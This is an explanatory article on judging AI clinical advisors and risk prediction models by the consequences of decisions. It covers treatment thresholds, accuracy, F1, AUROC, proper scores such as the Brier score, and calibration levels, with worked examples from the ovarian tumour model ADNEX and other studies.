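# Judging AI Clinical Advisors by the Consequences of Decisions

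## AI clinical advisors, risk predictions and treatment thresholds

An AI clinical advisor is software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a recommended action for a patient. The clinician still decides whether to operate, prescribe, order a scan or send the patient home. Some advisors are statistical formulas with a few inputs. Others are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. Evaluations of these tools mostly report how often the output is right. Researchers in clinical prediction, the branch of medical statistics that builds and tests risk models, study what happens when clinicians act on the output, which requires a few definitions and one formula from decision theory.

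Clinicians have adopted the newest of these tools very quickly. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly users of OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of their queries. The researchers did not measure patient outcomes.

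### Three kinds of advisor

The oldest kind of AI clinical advisor outputs a risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines one such model, ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It combines nine facts about the patient, including her age, the tumour's diameter, the level of a blood marker and several ultrasound features. A surgeon can use the result to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, or to decide whether to refer the patient to a cancer centre. Among women given a risk of 30%, about 30 in every 100 should turn out to have cancer.

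A classifier outputs a label instead. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, list image classification and lesion detection among the well-defined tasks for which developers built most earlier medical AI. Such software might mark a chest X-ray as positive or negative for pneumonia. Classifiers can also work from text. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four freely downloadable language models written descriptions of 768 women and had each model classify each woman's risk of diabetes as high or low. Such a label usually comes from applying a cut-off to a number.

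Language models can also give advice in sentences. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a tool named AI Consult to check clinicians' electronic notes for possible errors. Clinicians used the first version in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background when clinicians record information such as vital signs or physical examination findings. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with prompting the referral of an infant with a possible heart defect. Njeri said the child would otherwise have gone home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

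### Counting right and wrong answers

The *event* is the disease or outcome that a model predicts, such as cancer now or death within 30 days. *Prevalence* is the share of patients in a group who have the event. Both are less certain than they seem, because someone has to decide which patients have the event. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that when seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52.

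Once the event and the cut-off are agreed, every patient falls into one of four cells. The table shows the results of applying ADNEX to 1,000 women, 41% of them with a malignant tumour, when a risk of 10% or more counts as high. Its figures are scaled up from the percentages that Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) report for that cut-off in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*.

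| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 10% or higher | 398 true positives | 177 false positives | 575 |
| Risk below 10% | 12 false negatives | 413 true negatives | 425 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the event that the tool flags: 398 of 410, or 97%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the event that it does not flag: 413 of 590, or 70%. A clinician looking at a flagged patient wants the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged patients who have the event: 398 of 575, or 69%.

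All of these figures depend on the cut-off as well as the model. At a cut-off of 50%, ADNEX's sensitivity falls to 76% and its specificity rises to 90%. A paper that reports a risk model's sensitivity without the cut-off therefore omits information readers need to interpret it.

Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, and *odds* make this dependence easy to calculate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, p / (1 − p), so a 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, give the standard rule that the odds after a test result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.97 / 0.30, or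 about 3.2. Before the test, the odds of malignancy in the table are 410 to 590, or 0.69. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives odds of about 2.25, or a probability of 69%, which matches the positive predictive value calculated directly from the table.

In one study of 17 centres, 26% of the women at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at the other, less specialised hospitals. If the same tool is used at a hospital with a prevalence of 10%, the starting odds are 1 to 9, the odds after a positive result are 0.36, and the positive predictive value drops to 26%, so most of the women it flags have benign tumours. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new hospital, which they seldom do exactly.

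*Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, a risk of 10% has −2.2 and a risk of 90% has +2.2. On this scale, evidence adds instead of multiplying. Logistic regression, the family of methods behind ADNEX, sums the contribution of each fact about the patient to the log-odds, then converts the total into a probability.

### The decision threshold

To decide whether a 10% risk justifies treatment, a clinician needs to know how much the treatment helps a patient who has the event and how much it harms one who does not. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in a 1975 paper, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the algebra.

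Suppose that a patient has the event with probability p, that the choice is to treat or not to treat, and that no further test is available. Each of the four possible results has some value to the patient, or *utility*:

- U1: treated, with the event
- U2: treated, without the event
- U3: untreated, with the event
- U4: untreated, without the event

The expected value of each choice is the average over the two states the patient may be in:

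treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Call U1 − U3 the benefit B, which is what a patient with the event gains from treatment. Call U4 − U2 the harm H, which is what a patient without the event loses by it. Subtracting the value of not treating from the value of treating leaves p × B − (1 − p) × H. Treatment is the better choice when this is above zero, and so when the odds p / (1 − p) exceed H / B. In terms of probability:

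treat when p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good.

For ADNEX, Wynants and colleagues measure each result by the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness. They estimate 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer that surgeons treat in time, 5% for unneeded surgery on a benign tumour, and 0% for a benign tumour left alone. The benefit of treating a cancer is 95 − 15 = 80 and the harm of unneeded surgery is 5, so the treatment threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. Among 100 women with a risk of 10%, which is above the threshold, operating on everyone leads to 6 deaths or severe illnesses, and operating on no one leads to 9.5. Among 100 women with a risk of 3%, which is below it, operating on everyone leads to 5.3, and operating on no one leads to about 2.9. The estimates are rough, and Wynants and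 colleagues warn that reliable data on such harms are rare.

Clinicians often use a 10% risk threshold for ADNEX. At that risk, one woman in ten has cancer, so operating on all ten means nine unnecessary operations for one needed operation. Choosing 10% as the threshold means accepting at most nine unnecessary operations for each needed one, which values the benefit of treating one cancer at nine times the harm of one unnecessary operation. A threshold of 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each needed one, and a threshold of 40% accepts up to three for every two. These ratios apply to patients at the threshold, not to everyone treated. Most women flagged at the 10% threshold have risks far above 10%, and the table shows fewer than half as many false positives as true positives.

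H and B in the formula describe a treatment and the person who would receive it, not the model. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that a clinician may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because the disease kills quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Clinicians can also disagree about the threshold for the same model and treatment. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%. In 2013 American heart associations lowered the risk at which they advised preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and a later US task force raised it.

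Patients also differ in how much they mind the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this. For example, a drug might halve a 20% chance of a serious complication in people who have the disease, but cause serious harm in 1% of everyone who takes it. A patient who minds the complication and the drug's harm equally should take the drug when the probability of disease exceeds 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.2), or 10%. For a patient who minds the drug's harm twice as much, the threshold is 20%.

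Choosing a cut-off from the data alone can ignore the consequences of errors. Picking the one that misclassifies the fewest patients, for example, treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. For ADNEX, this method gives a cut-off of 31%, five times the threshold that Wynants and colleagues derive from the consequences. Classifiers that output only a label have the same problem, but it is harder to see. With no instruction about how to weigh the two kinds of error, one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the high-risk label to 88% of the women with diabetes and 51% of those without it. These rates imply a relative weighting of missed cases and false alarms that no patient or clinician chose.

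Treatment thresholds are often criticised because nobody can put a number on the harm of a mastectomy or of antibiotic resistance. Nixon and colleagues consider this the main reason thresholds are little used at the bedside. They instead start from the patient's risk, p, and calculate how many times worse undertreatment would have to be than overtreatment to justify acting, which is (1 − p) / p. Their example is a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if wrongly withholding them is at least about 16 times as bad as wrongly giving them. Nixon and colleagues judge that it is not, and advise waiting. On Wynants and colleagues' figures, the same 6% risk is enough to justify ovarian surgery. The clinician still has to judge whether the ratio of harms is above or below 16, but does not need to give it an exact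 value.

Many models predict an event that the treatment would prevent, such as another blood clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting this event twice, once as the disease and once as its consequence. The treatment threshold for the risk of the event is then the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events that treatment prevents. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for cases where a further test is available. The clinician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

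### What "validated" can mean

The rule "treat above the threshold" works only if the predicted risks are accurate, and the usual evidence for calling a model "validated" does not establish this. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe researchers who call a model validated because its AUROC on new patients exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, but find no scientific basis for such cut-offs. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a random patient with the event gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women whose data its developers had not used to build it.

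Whether the predicted risks are accurate is a separate question, which statisticians call calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX risk by 100. The order of the patients would stay the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.91, but a woman with an 80% risk of cancer would be given a risk of 0.8% and fall below any sensible threshold for surgery.

Accurate risk predictions may still be useless. If every patient in a clinic has a risk between 15% and 60% and the threshold for operating is 10%, everyone gets the operation with or without the model. Researchers therefore use net benefit to judge whether decisions based on a model do more good than harm. Net benefit is true positives minus false positives, with the false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues are firm that good ranking and good calibration do not by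 themselves justify using a model to guide surgery.

Net benefit assumes that clinicians do what the threshold implies. Whether *patients fare better when clinicians have the tool* also depends on whether clinicians read the output, believe it when they should, and have a treatment to offer. For a language model that comments in words, this may be the easiest of the four questions to ask, since ranking and calibration both need a score. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) notes that calibration applies only where the score is meant as a probability.

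AI Consult improved expert ratings of treatment plans but did not clearly reduce treatment failure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 Kenyan clinicians to work with or without the tool. The odds that expert reviewers judged a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), a range that includes both a substantial reduction and a slight increase.

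## What accuracy measures and what it leaves out

The Kenyan trial followed patients for 14 days after the clinician's decision. Evaluations of clinical AI rarely follow patients after the decision. They usually compare a tool's output with the correct answer for each patient and summarise the comparison in one number, such as accuracy, F1 or AUROC.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

*Accuracy* is the share of patients whom a tool classifies correctly:

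accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all patients

At a 10% cut-off, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX correctly classifies 811 (398 + 413) of the 1,000 women in the earlier table, an accuracy of 81%. This figure estimates how often the label will be right for similar patients at the same cut-off. It does not separate missed cancers from false alarms, so a useless tool can have high accuracy. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of clinical notes, where a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

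Researchers often turn to *F1* when the event is rare. It combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, which computer scientists call recall and precision. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either of the two is low:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The model that always answers "negative" has an F1 of 0. The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so it suits tasks where they can't be counted. For example, a scan has no definite number of places without a lesion. Van Calster and colleagues otherwise reject F1 but make no claim about software that detects lesions. In a treatment decision, however, each true negative is a patient who avoids an unnecessary treatment.

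To calculate the *AUROC*, the measure of ranking from the previous section, pair every patient who has the event with every patient who does not:

AUROC = pairs in which the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk / all pairs

Suppose that two patients with the event have predicted risks of 80% and 30%, and three patients without it have risks of 60%, 20% and 10%. Matching each patient with the event to each patient without it gives six pairs. The patient with the event has the higher predicted risk in five of them, so the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is 5/6, or 0.83. The curve plots sensitivity against (1 − specificity) at every possible cut-off. A low AUROC suggests that the developers need better predictors.

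Ranking patients by risk is enough when a hospital has fewer places, such as intensive care beds, than patients who would benefit from them. Staff then need to know whose risk is highest, but not exactly how high it is. For such cases, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends the AUROC if the number of places varies. If the number is known, it recommends counting the true cases among the patients selected.

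Some researchers object to using the AUROC for decisions that clinicians make patient by patient. Following a 2009 argument by the statistician David Hand, they show that the AUROC of a well-calibrated model is equivalent to an average of its errors over many thresholds, and that the model's own predicted risks determine how much each threshold counts. Comparing two models by AUROC can therefore weigh misses against false alarms differently for each model, even though the patients and the treatment are the same.

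### The argument against accuracy

The argument's premise is that a miss and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Flores and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may lead to death, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction.

As the previous section showed, the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm determines the decision threshold. The threshold is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad.

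Accuracy gives every error the same weight, and so corresponds to a ratio of one and a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues show this with a quantity called *regret*, the average cost of a tool's errors compared with perfect classification. For a decision threshold c,

regret = c × (false positives per patient) + (1 − c) × (false negatives per patient)

When c is 0.5, both errors have a weight of one half, and accuracy equals 1 − 2 × regret. At any other threshold, accuracy and regret can rank two tools differently unless one tool makes fewer errors of both kinds, which makes it better under any weighting.

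A study that flags patients with a risk of 10% or more and then reports accuracy is inconsistent, because the 10% cut-off implies that a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, while accuracy gives the two errors equal weight.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two tools examine the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 95 |
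| False negatives (misses) | 40 | 5 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 18 | 180 |
| True negatives | 882 | 720 |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 81.5% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Weight of errors, if a miss counts as nine false alarms | 378 | 225 |

Tool A is far more accurate, but B is the better tool if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because A's errors then weigh 40 × 9 + 18 = 378 and B's weigh 5 × 9 + 180 = 225. A tool that flagged nobody would also be more accurate than B, at 90%, but its 100 misses would weigh 900.

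Which tool is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Tool A misses 35 more patients than tool B but raises 162 fewer false alarms. The two are equally good when one miss is as bad as 162 / 35, or about 4.6, false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold of about 18%. B is better below that threshold and A above it. The clinicians who gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX would disagree about which of these tools to buy.

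F1 also favours tool A, and its value depends on which group the evaluator calls the event. If the tools' task were to identify healthy patients, the same classifications would give A an F1 of 0.97 instead of 0.67.

*Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, favours tool B by 87.5% to 79%. McKinney and colleagues recommend it for rare conditions. In effect, it weights a miss relative to a false alarm by the ratio of healthy to diseased patients, which is nine to one in this example. In a clinic where half the patients had the disease, it would count the two errors equally, although a miss would do as much harm there as in any other clinic.

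### Proper measures

Accuracy's second defect concerns the predicted risks themselves. Statisticians call a measure *proper* if no wrong set of probabilities can score better, on average, than the correct one.

If 100 patients each have a 30% risk of an event and the decision threshold is 10%, a model that gives all of them the correct risk flags everyone and is right about 30 patients on average. A model that wrongly gives them a 5% risk flags nobody and is right about 70, so it has the higher accuracy. But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the second model's 30 misses are as bad as 270 false alarms, compared with the first model's 70.

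The *Brier score* avoids this defect. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event, so lower is better. The correct risk of 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and the false risk of 5% gives 0.27. Any risk other than 30% has a worse expected score, which makes the Brier score *strictly proper*. The AUROC is *semi-proper*, meaning that wrong probabilities can equal the score of the correct ones but cannot beat it. Net benefit is also semi-proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each risk falls on.

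Van Calster and colleagues tested these properties by simulating a population in which they knew every patient's true risk. The prevalence was 30% and the treatment threshold was 10%. They generated 2,000 samples of 1,000 patients each and compared the true risks with ten distorted versions. One version divided every risk below 50% by ten and pushed the higher risks towards 100%, so a patient with a 40% risk appeared to have a 4% risk and went untreated.

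This distortion raised accuracy from 41% to 74% but lowered net benefit from 0.231 to 0.096, because the distorted model missed many patients whom clinicians should have treated. F1 could also be manipulated, rising from 0.50 for the true risks to 0.56 for a version that exaggerated the difference between patients above and below the average risk.

The same thing happened with real patients. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on a group of women and found that its predicted risks were too low on average. Correcting the risks improved its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118 and hardly changed its net benefit at the 10% threshold, but its accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. The correction moved more women above 10%, and most of these additional women had benign tumours. A developer choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the uncorrected one.

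Accuracy becomes semi-proper when the decision threshold is 50%, and F1 and balanced accuracy become semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues consider such thresholds rare in medicine.

A proper measure can still give weight to thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues prove that the Brier score equals regret averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. Assel and colleagues criticised the score in 2017 for including clinically irrelevant thresholds, such as 80% for a doctor deciding on a biopsy. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible range.

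They tested it on four models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a certain risk, but experts disagree about whether that risk is 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, which Flores and colleagues had tuned for decisions at 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.042 against 0.026 for each of the others. Its AUROC was 0.59, slightly below the best model's 0.61. But at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, its average regret was 18% lower than the other three models'. Anyone choosing by AUROC or the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model that did best at the thresholds clinicians use.

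### The assessment of 32 measures

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) applies two criteria to 32 performance measures. A measure should be proper, and it should have a clear purpose, meaning that it either describes statistical performance alone or assesses decisions and accounts correctly for the harms of errors.

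Seventeen measures met both criteria, including the AUROC, the Brier score, all six measures of calibration and net benefit. Fourteen met one, including accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, which have a clear purpose but are not proper at a given clinical threshold. Only F1 met neither. Because it leaves out true negatives, it implicitly values some errors differently from others, but those values are not based on harms to patients.

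Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study of a model's performance report four items:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks in patients with the event and in patients without it

They have no objection to sensitivity and specificity as additional description, provided that researchers report both.

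The second criterion comes from decision theory, so measures built on decision theory were likely to do well. Andrew Vickers, who co-wrote the assessment, helped invent the decision curve. A reader who rejects that framework could also reject the second criterion. Properness does not depend on the framework in the same way, because it is a mathematical property that anyone can check. Accuracy and F1 lack this property, so they fail even without the second criterion.

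Guidance on F1 conflicts. McKinney and colleagues, in a primer revised in October 2026, call it useful when one class is rare. When false positives matter, they also suggest the area under the precision-recall curve, which is related to F1 but covers all cut-offs. Van Calster and colleagues advise against both measures and see no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading when events are rare. F1 does expose a model that never flags anyone, the failure that concerns McKinney and colleagues. Reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value separately would also expose it, and would show readers which kind of error the tool makes.

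### What studies report

Flores and colleagues used a language model to identify the evaluation measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. At ICML, a general conference, and FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, AUROC was the most common measure. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or another strictly proper score, and at ICML fewer than 5% did.

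Medical researchers report calibration more often, though far from always. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers patients with sepsis in intensive care. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* reviews models that detect and predict muscle loss in old age, and *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* reviews models that predict which surgical patients will keep taking opioids. The table shows how many studies in each review reported calibration and clinical utility, except that the opioid figures are for performance estimates instead of studies.

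| Subject of the review | Total | Calibration | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis in intensive care | 75 | 38 (51%) | 37 (49%) |
| Sarcopenia | 28 | 10 (36%) | 6 (21%) |
| Opioid use after surgery | 35 | 22 (63%) | 11 (31%) |

In the sepsis review, 64 of the 75 studies gave an AUROC. Only five of the 35 opioid estimates included calibration, a decision curve and a test on outside patients. The calibration column may overstate how many studies assessed calibration, since the opioid review accepted Brier scores and goodness-of-fit tests as evidence of it. Van Calster and colleagues consider goodness-of-fit tests misleading, because a study with too few patients to detect a problem can pass one. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of 45 studies of sepsis after abdominal surgery, counted explicit calibration analyses separately and found them in nine.

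Studies check calibration no more often for models that have reached clinical use. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* found calibration checks in 32% of the studies that developed these models, 40% of those that tested them on outside patients and 29% of those that assessed their impact.

Evaluations of language models also rely heavily on accuracy. Bedi and colleagues proposed seven categories for testing language models in health care, and listed "calibration and uncertainty" separately from accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* adopted these categories and added an eighth, readability and usability, because the studies it reviewed had repeatedly measured it. *Large language models in healthcare*, which covers medicine as a whole, found that researchers most often reported task performance as accuracy on benchmarks, and that only a minority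 of studies reported calibration. Calibration goes unreported partly because a model that answers in prose may give no probability to check, but researchers can ask for one. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* used this approach with medical exam questions, and found that a model could be highly accurate and still overconfident.

Two reporting guidelines address these omissions. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, applies to studies that develop or test prediction models. It asks researchers to name every measure and plot they used to assess performance, such as those for discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, and to explain why they chose them. TRIPOD-LLM, the version for language models, asks for measures of output quality, such as consistency, relevance, accuracy and errors, and for an explanation of how they relate to the task the model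 will perform in practice. If the model classifies patients, researchers should also explain how they arrived at any probabilities and thresholds.

Both guidelines are about reporting. A study that measured only accuracy and gave its reasons could satisfy these items.

Few studies follow the guidelines closely. None of the 28 sarcopenia studies met every applicable item of TRIPOD+AI, and the best met 42 of 50. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that machine learning studies met 28% of TRIPOD+AI on average, while studies using conventional statistics met 38% of the older TRIPOD checklist. The checklists differ, so the two figures are hard to compare, but both are low. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 language model studies against TRIPOD-LLM. Many omitted details of their data and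 prompts, and few discussed how clinicians would use the model.

### What can be said for accuracy

Evaluators can calculate accuracy without asking anyone how bad a missed case is, which is attractive because people disagree about such harms and reliable data on them are scarce. But using accuracy still means weighting a missed case and a false alarm equally. For ADNEX, that one-to-one ratio is outside the range that clinicians proposed.

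An evaluator also does not need to know the exact ratio to choose between tools A and B, only whether a miss is more or less than 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If clinicians are divided on that, the evaluator can report the ratio at which the order changes and let each hospital decide. Publishing all four cells of the table lets readers apply their own ratio. Readers who see only an accuracy of 94.2% can work out that tool A made 58 errors, but not how many were misses. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total could be anywhere from 58, if all the errors were false alarms, to 522, if all were misses.

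Accuracy is a more suitable measure when no single action follows from the answer. An exam question has one correct option and affects no patient, so counting correct answers measures what the examiner wants to know. Accuracy also suits early research into whether a model has learned anything about a disease. Even in these cases, the AUROC and the Brier score are alternatives if the model gives probabilities. Neither requires an agreed action, and a model cannot improve its expected score on either by distorting the risks.

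Exam results become a problem when developers present them as evidence that a model is ready for patients. McKinney and colleagues write that multiple-choice benchmarks can give an early signal of performance, but that researchers increasingly consider them insufficient for testing clinical readiness. These tests measure factual recall more than usefulness in practice, and they often cover a single moment in a patient's care instead of its full course. A wrong answer about the history of a disease also loses as many marks as one about a dangerous dose.

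Accuracy depends on prevalence, so the same percentage can mean different things on different tasks. This weakens the remaining argument for accuracy, which is that it gives every task a percentage and so allows comparison across tasks. A tool can reach 90% accuracy by flagging nobody when 10% of patients have the disease, but 90% is a real achievement when half of them do. Prevalence can also change which tool has the higher accuracy. If tools A and B kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where half the patients had the disease, A's accuracy would fall from 94.2% to 79% and B's would rise from 81.5% to 87.5%.

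Comparing models is much more reliable when they all answer the same questions, and the result shows which model makes fewer errors on that set. McKinney and colleagues count easy comparison among the strengths of benchmarks, but they warn that an overall score can hide differences between tasks. MedHELM, one of the broader benchmarks, covers 121 clinical tasks, from decision support to administration. The model with the highest average could still be poor at the one task a hospital wants it for.

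## Whether predicted risks match observed risks

Two models can rank patients equally well and still lead clinicians to treat very different numbers of people. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a test on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom, QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776. But at the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206 because it overestimated risk.

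*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and the observed frequency of the event. Researchers can check it for any advisor that gives a probability, including a language model that states its confidence. Calibration also matters when no treatment threshold is involved. For example, a model that overestimates the chance of a live birth after fertility treatment gives couples false hope, even if it ranks them accurately by their chance of success.

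### Why the AUROC cannot detect wrong risks

As the first section showed, dividing every risk from the ovarian tumour model ADNEX by 100 does not change its AUROC, because the patients stay in the same order, but it would greatly change decisions. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The predicted risks added up to about 353 expected cancers. After division by 100, they would add up to about 3.5, and no woman's predicted risk could exceed 1%. Surgeons using a 10% threshold would therefore miss all 434 cancers.

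If a model's predicted risks were all divided by the same number, they would still rank patients in the same order, and anyone who knew that number could reverse the division. Wrong predicted risks are therefore often easier to correct than poor ranking of patients.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before:

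- *Mean calibration*: the average predicted risk equals the overall frequency of the event.
- *Weak calibration*: in addition, the predicted risks are on average neither too extreme nor too moderate.
- *Moderate calibration*: among patients with the same predicted risk, that share have the event. For example, 25 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 25% have it.
- *Strong calibration*: the predicted risk is correct for every combination of predictor values, such as every combination of age, tumour diameter and blood marker level.

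Mean calibration is easy to achieve and guarantees little. A model that gives every patient the overall frequency is calibrated in this sense but doesn't distinguish between patients. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a predicted risk of 5% and an actual risk of 15%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 45% and an actual risk of 35%. The average predicted risk and the average actual risk are both 25%. But at a 10% treatment threshold, the first half would go untreated even though their actual risk is 15%.

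Checking weak calibration would reveal that error, because the predicted risks are too extreme, but it can miss others. In one simulation, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues made the event depend on the logarithm of a blood marker, then fitted a model that used the marker itself. Weak calibration was perfect on the 10,000 patients used to fit the model, because standard logistic regression guarantees this on its own development data even when the formula is wrong. But the predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies in parts of the range.

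Moderate calibration, unlike weak calibration, guarantees that using a model does no harm on average. If a clinician treats only patients whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold, the event rate among them is at least the threshold, so treating them is at least as good as treating no one. The event rate among the remaining patients is below the threshold, so leaving them untreated is better than treating everyone.

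The guarantee covers the whole group of patients, and *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) points out that a moderately calibrated model can still be harmful in a subgroup. For example, a model might predict a 20% risk for 500 younger women, whose actual risk is 10%, and for 500 older women, whose actual risk is 30%. Overall, 20% of these women have the event, as predicted. At a treatment threshold of 15%, all of them receive treatment, although the younger women would do better without it.

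Strong calibration would prevent this, but Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues consider it utopian. The model would need the right mathematical form, including every curved relationship and every interaction between predictors. Its coefficients would have to be free of error, which takes unlimited data. Measurement error is another obstacle because it can differ between hospitals. Strong calibration only requires the risks to be correct given the predictors that the model uses, so a missing predictor does not rule it out.

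Researchers also could not confirm strong calibration if they achieved it. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated four predictors with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. In a test on 100 patients, many combinations contained a single patient, so their observed frequency could only be 0% or 100%. With 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for testing, the results for individual combinations still did not match the predictions, but with 10 million for each they matched almost perfectly. ADNEX has nine predictors, some continuous, so few women share exactly the same values.

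The practical goal is therefore moderate calibration. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues warn that aiming for stronger calibration encourages overly complex models, which often predict worse in new patients.

### The calibration intercept and slope

Evaluators measure mean and weak calibration by fitting two logistic regressions to data from patients whose outcomes are known. The only input to each is the model's predicted risk, p, expressed as log-odds, logit(p).

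Intercept model: logit P(event) = a + logit(p)

Slope model: logit P(event) = a + b × logit(p)

The *calibration intercept* is the value of a in the intercept model, where the coefficient of logit(p) is fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0. It is positive when the predicted risks are too low on average and negative when they are too high. In the test on 894 women, ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81. Adding 0.81 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.25. A predicted risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) therefore becomes odds of 1 to 4, or an actual risk of about 20%, and a predicted risk of 50% becomes about 69%.

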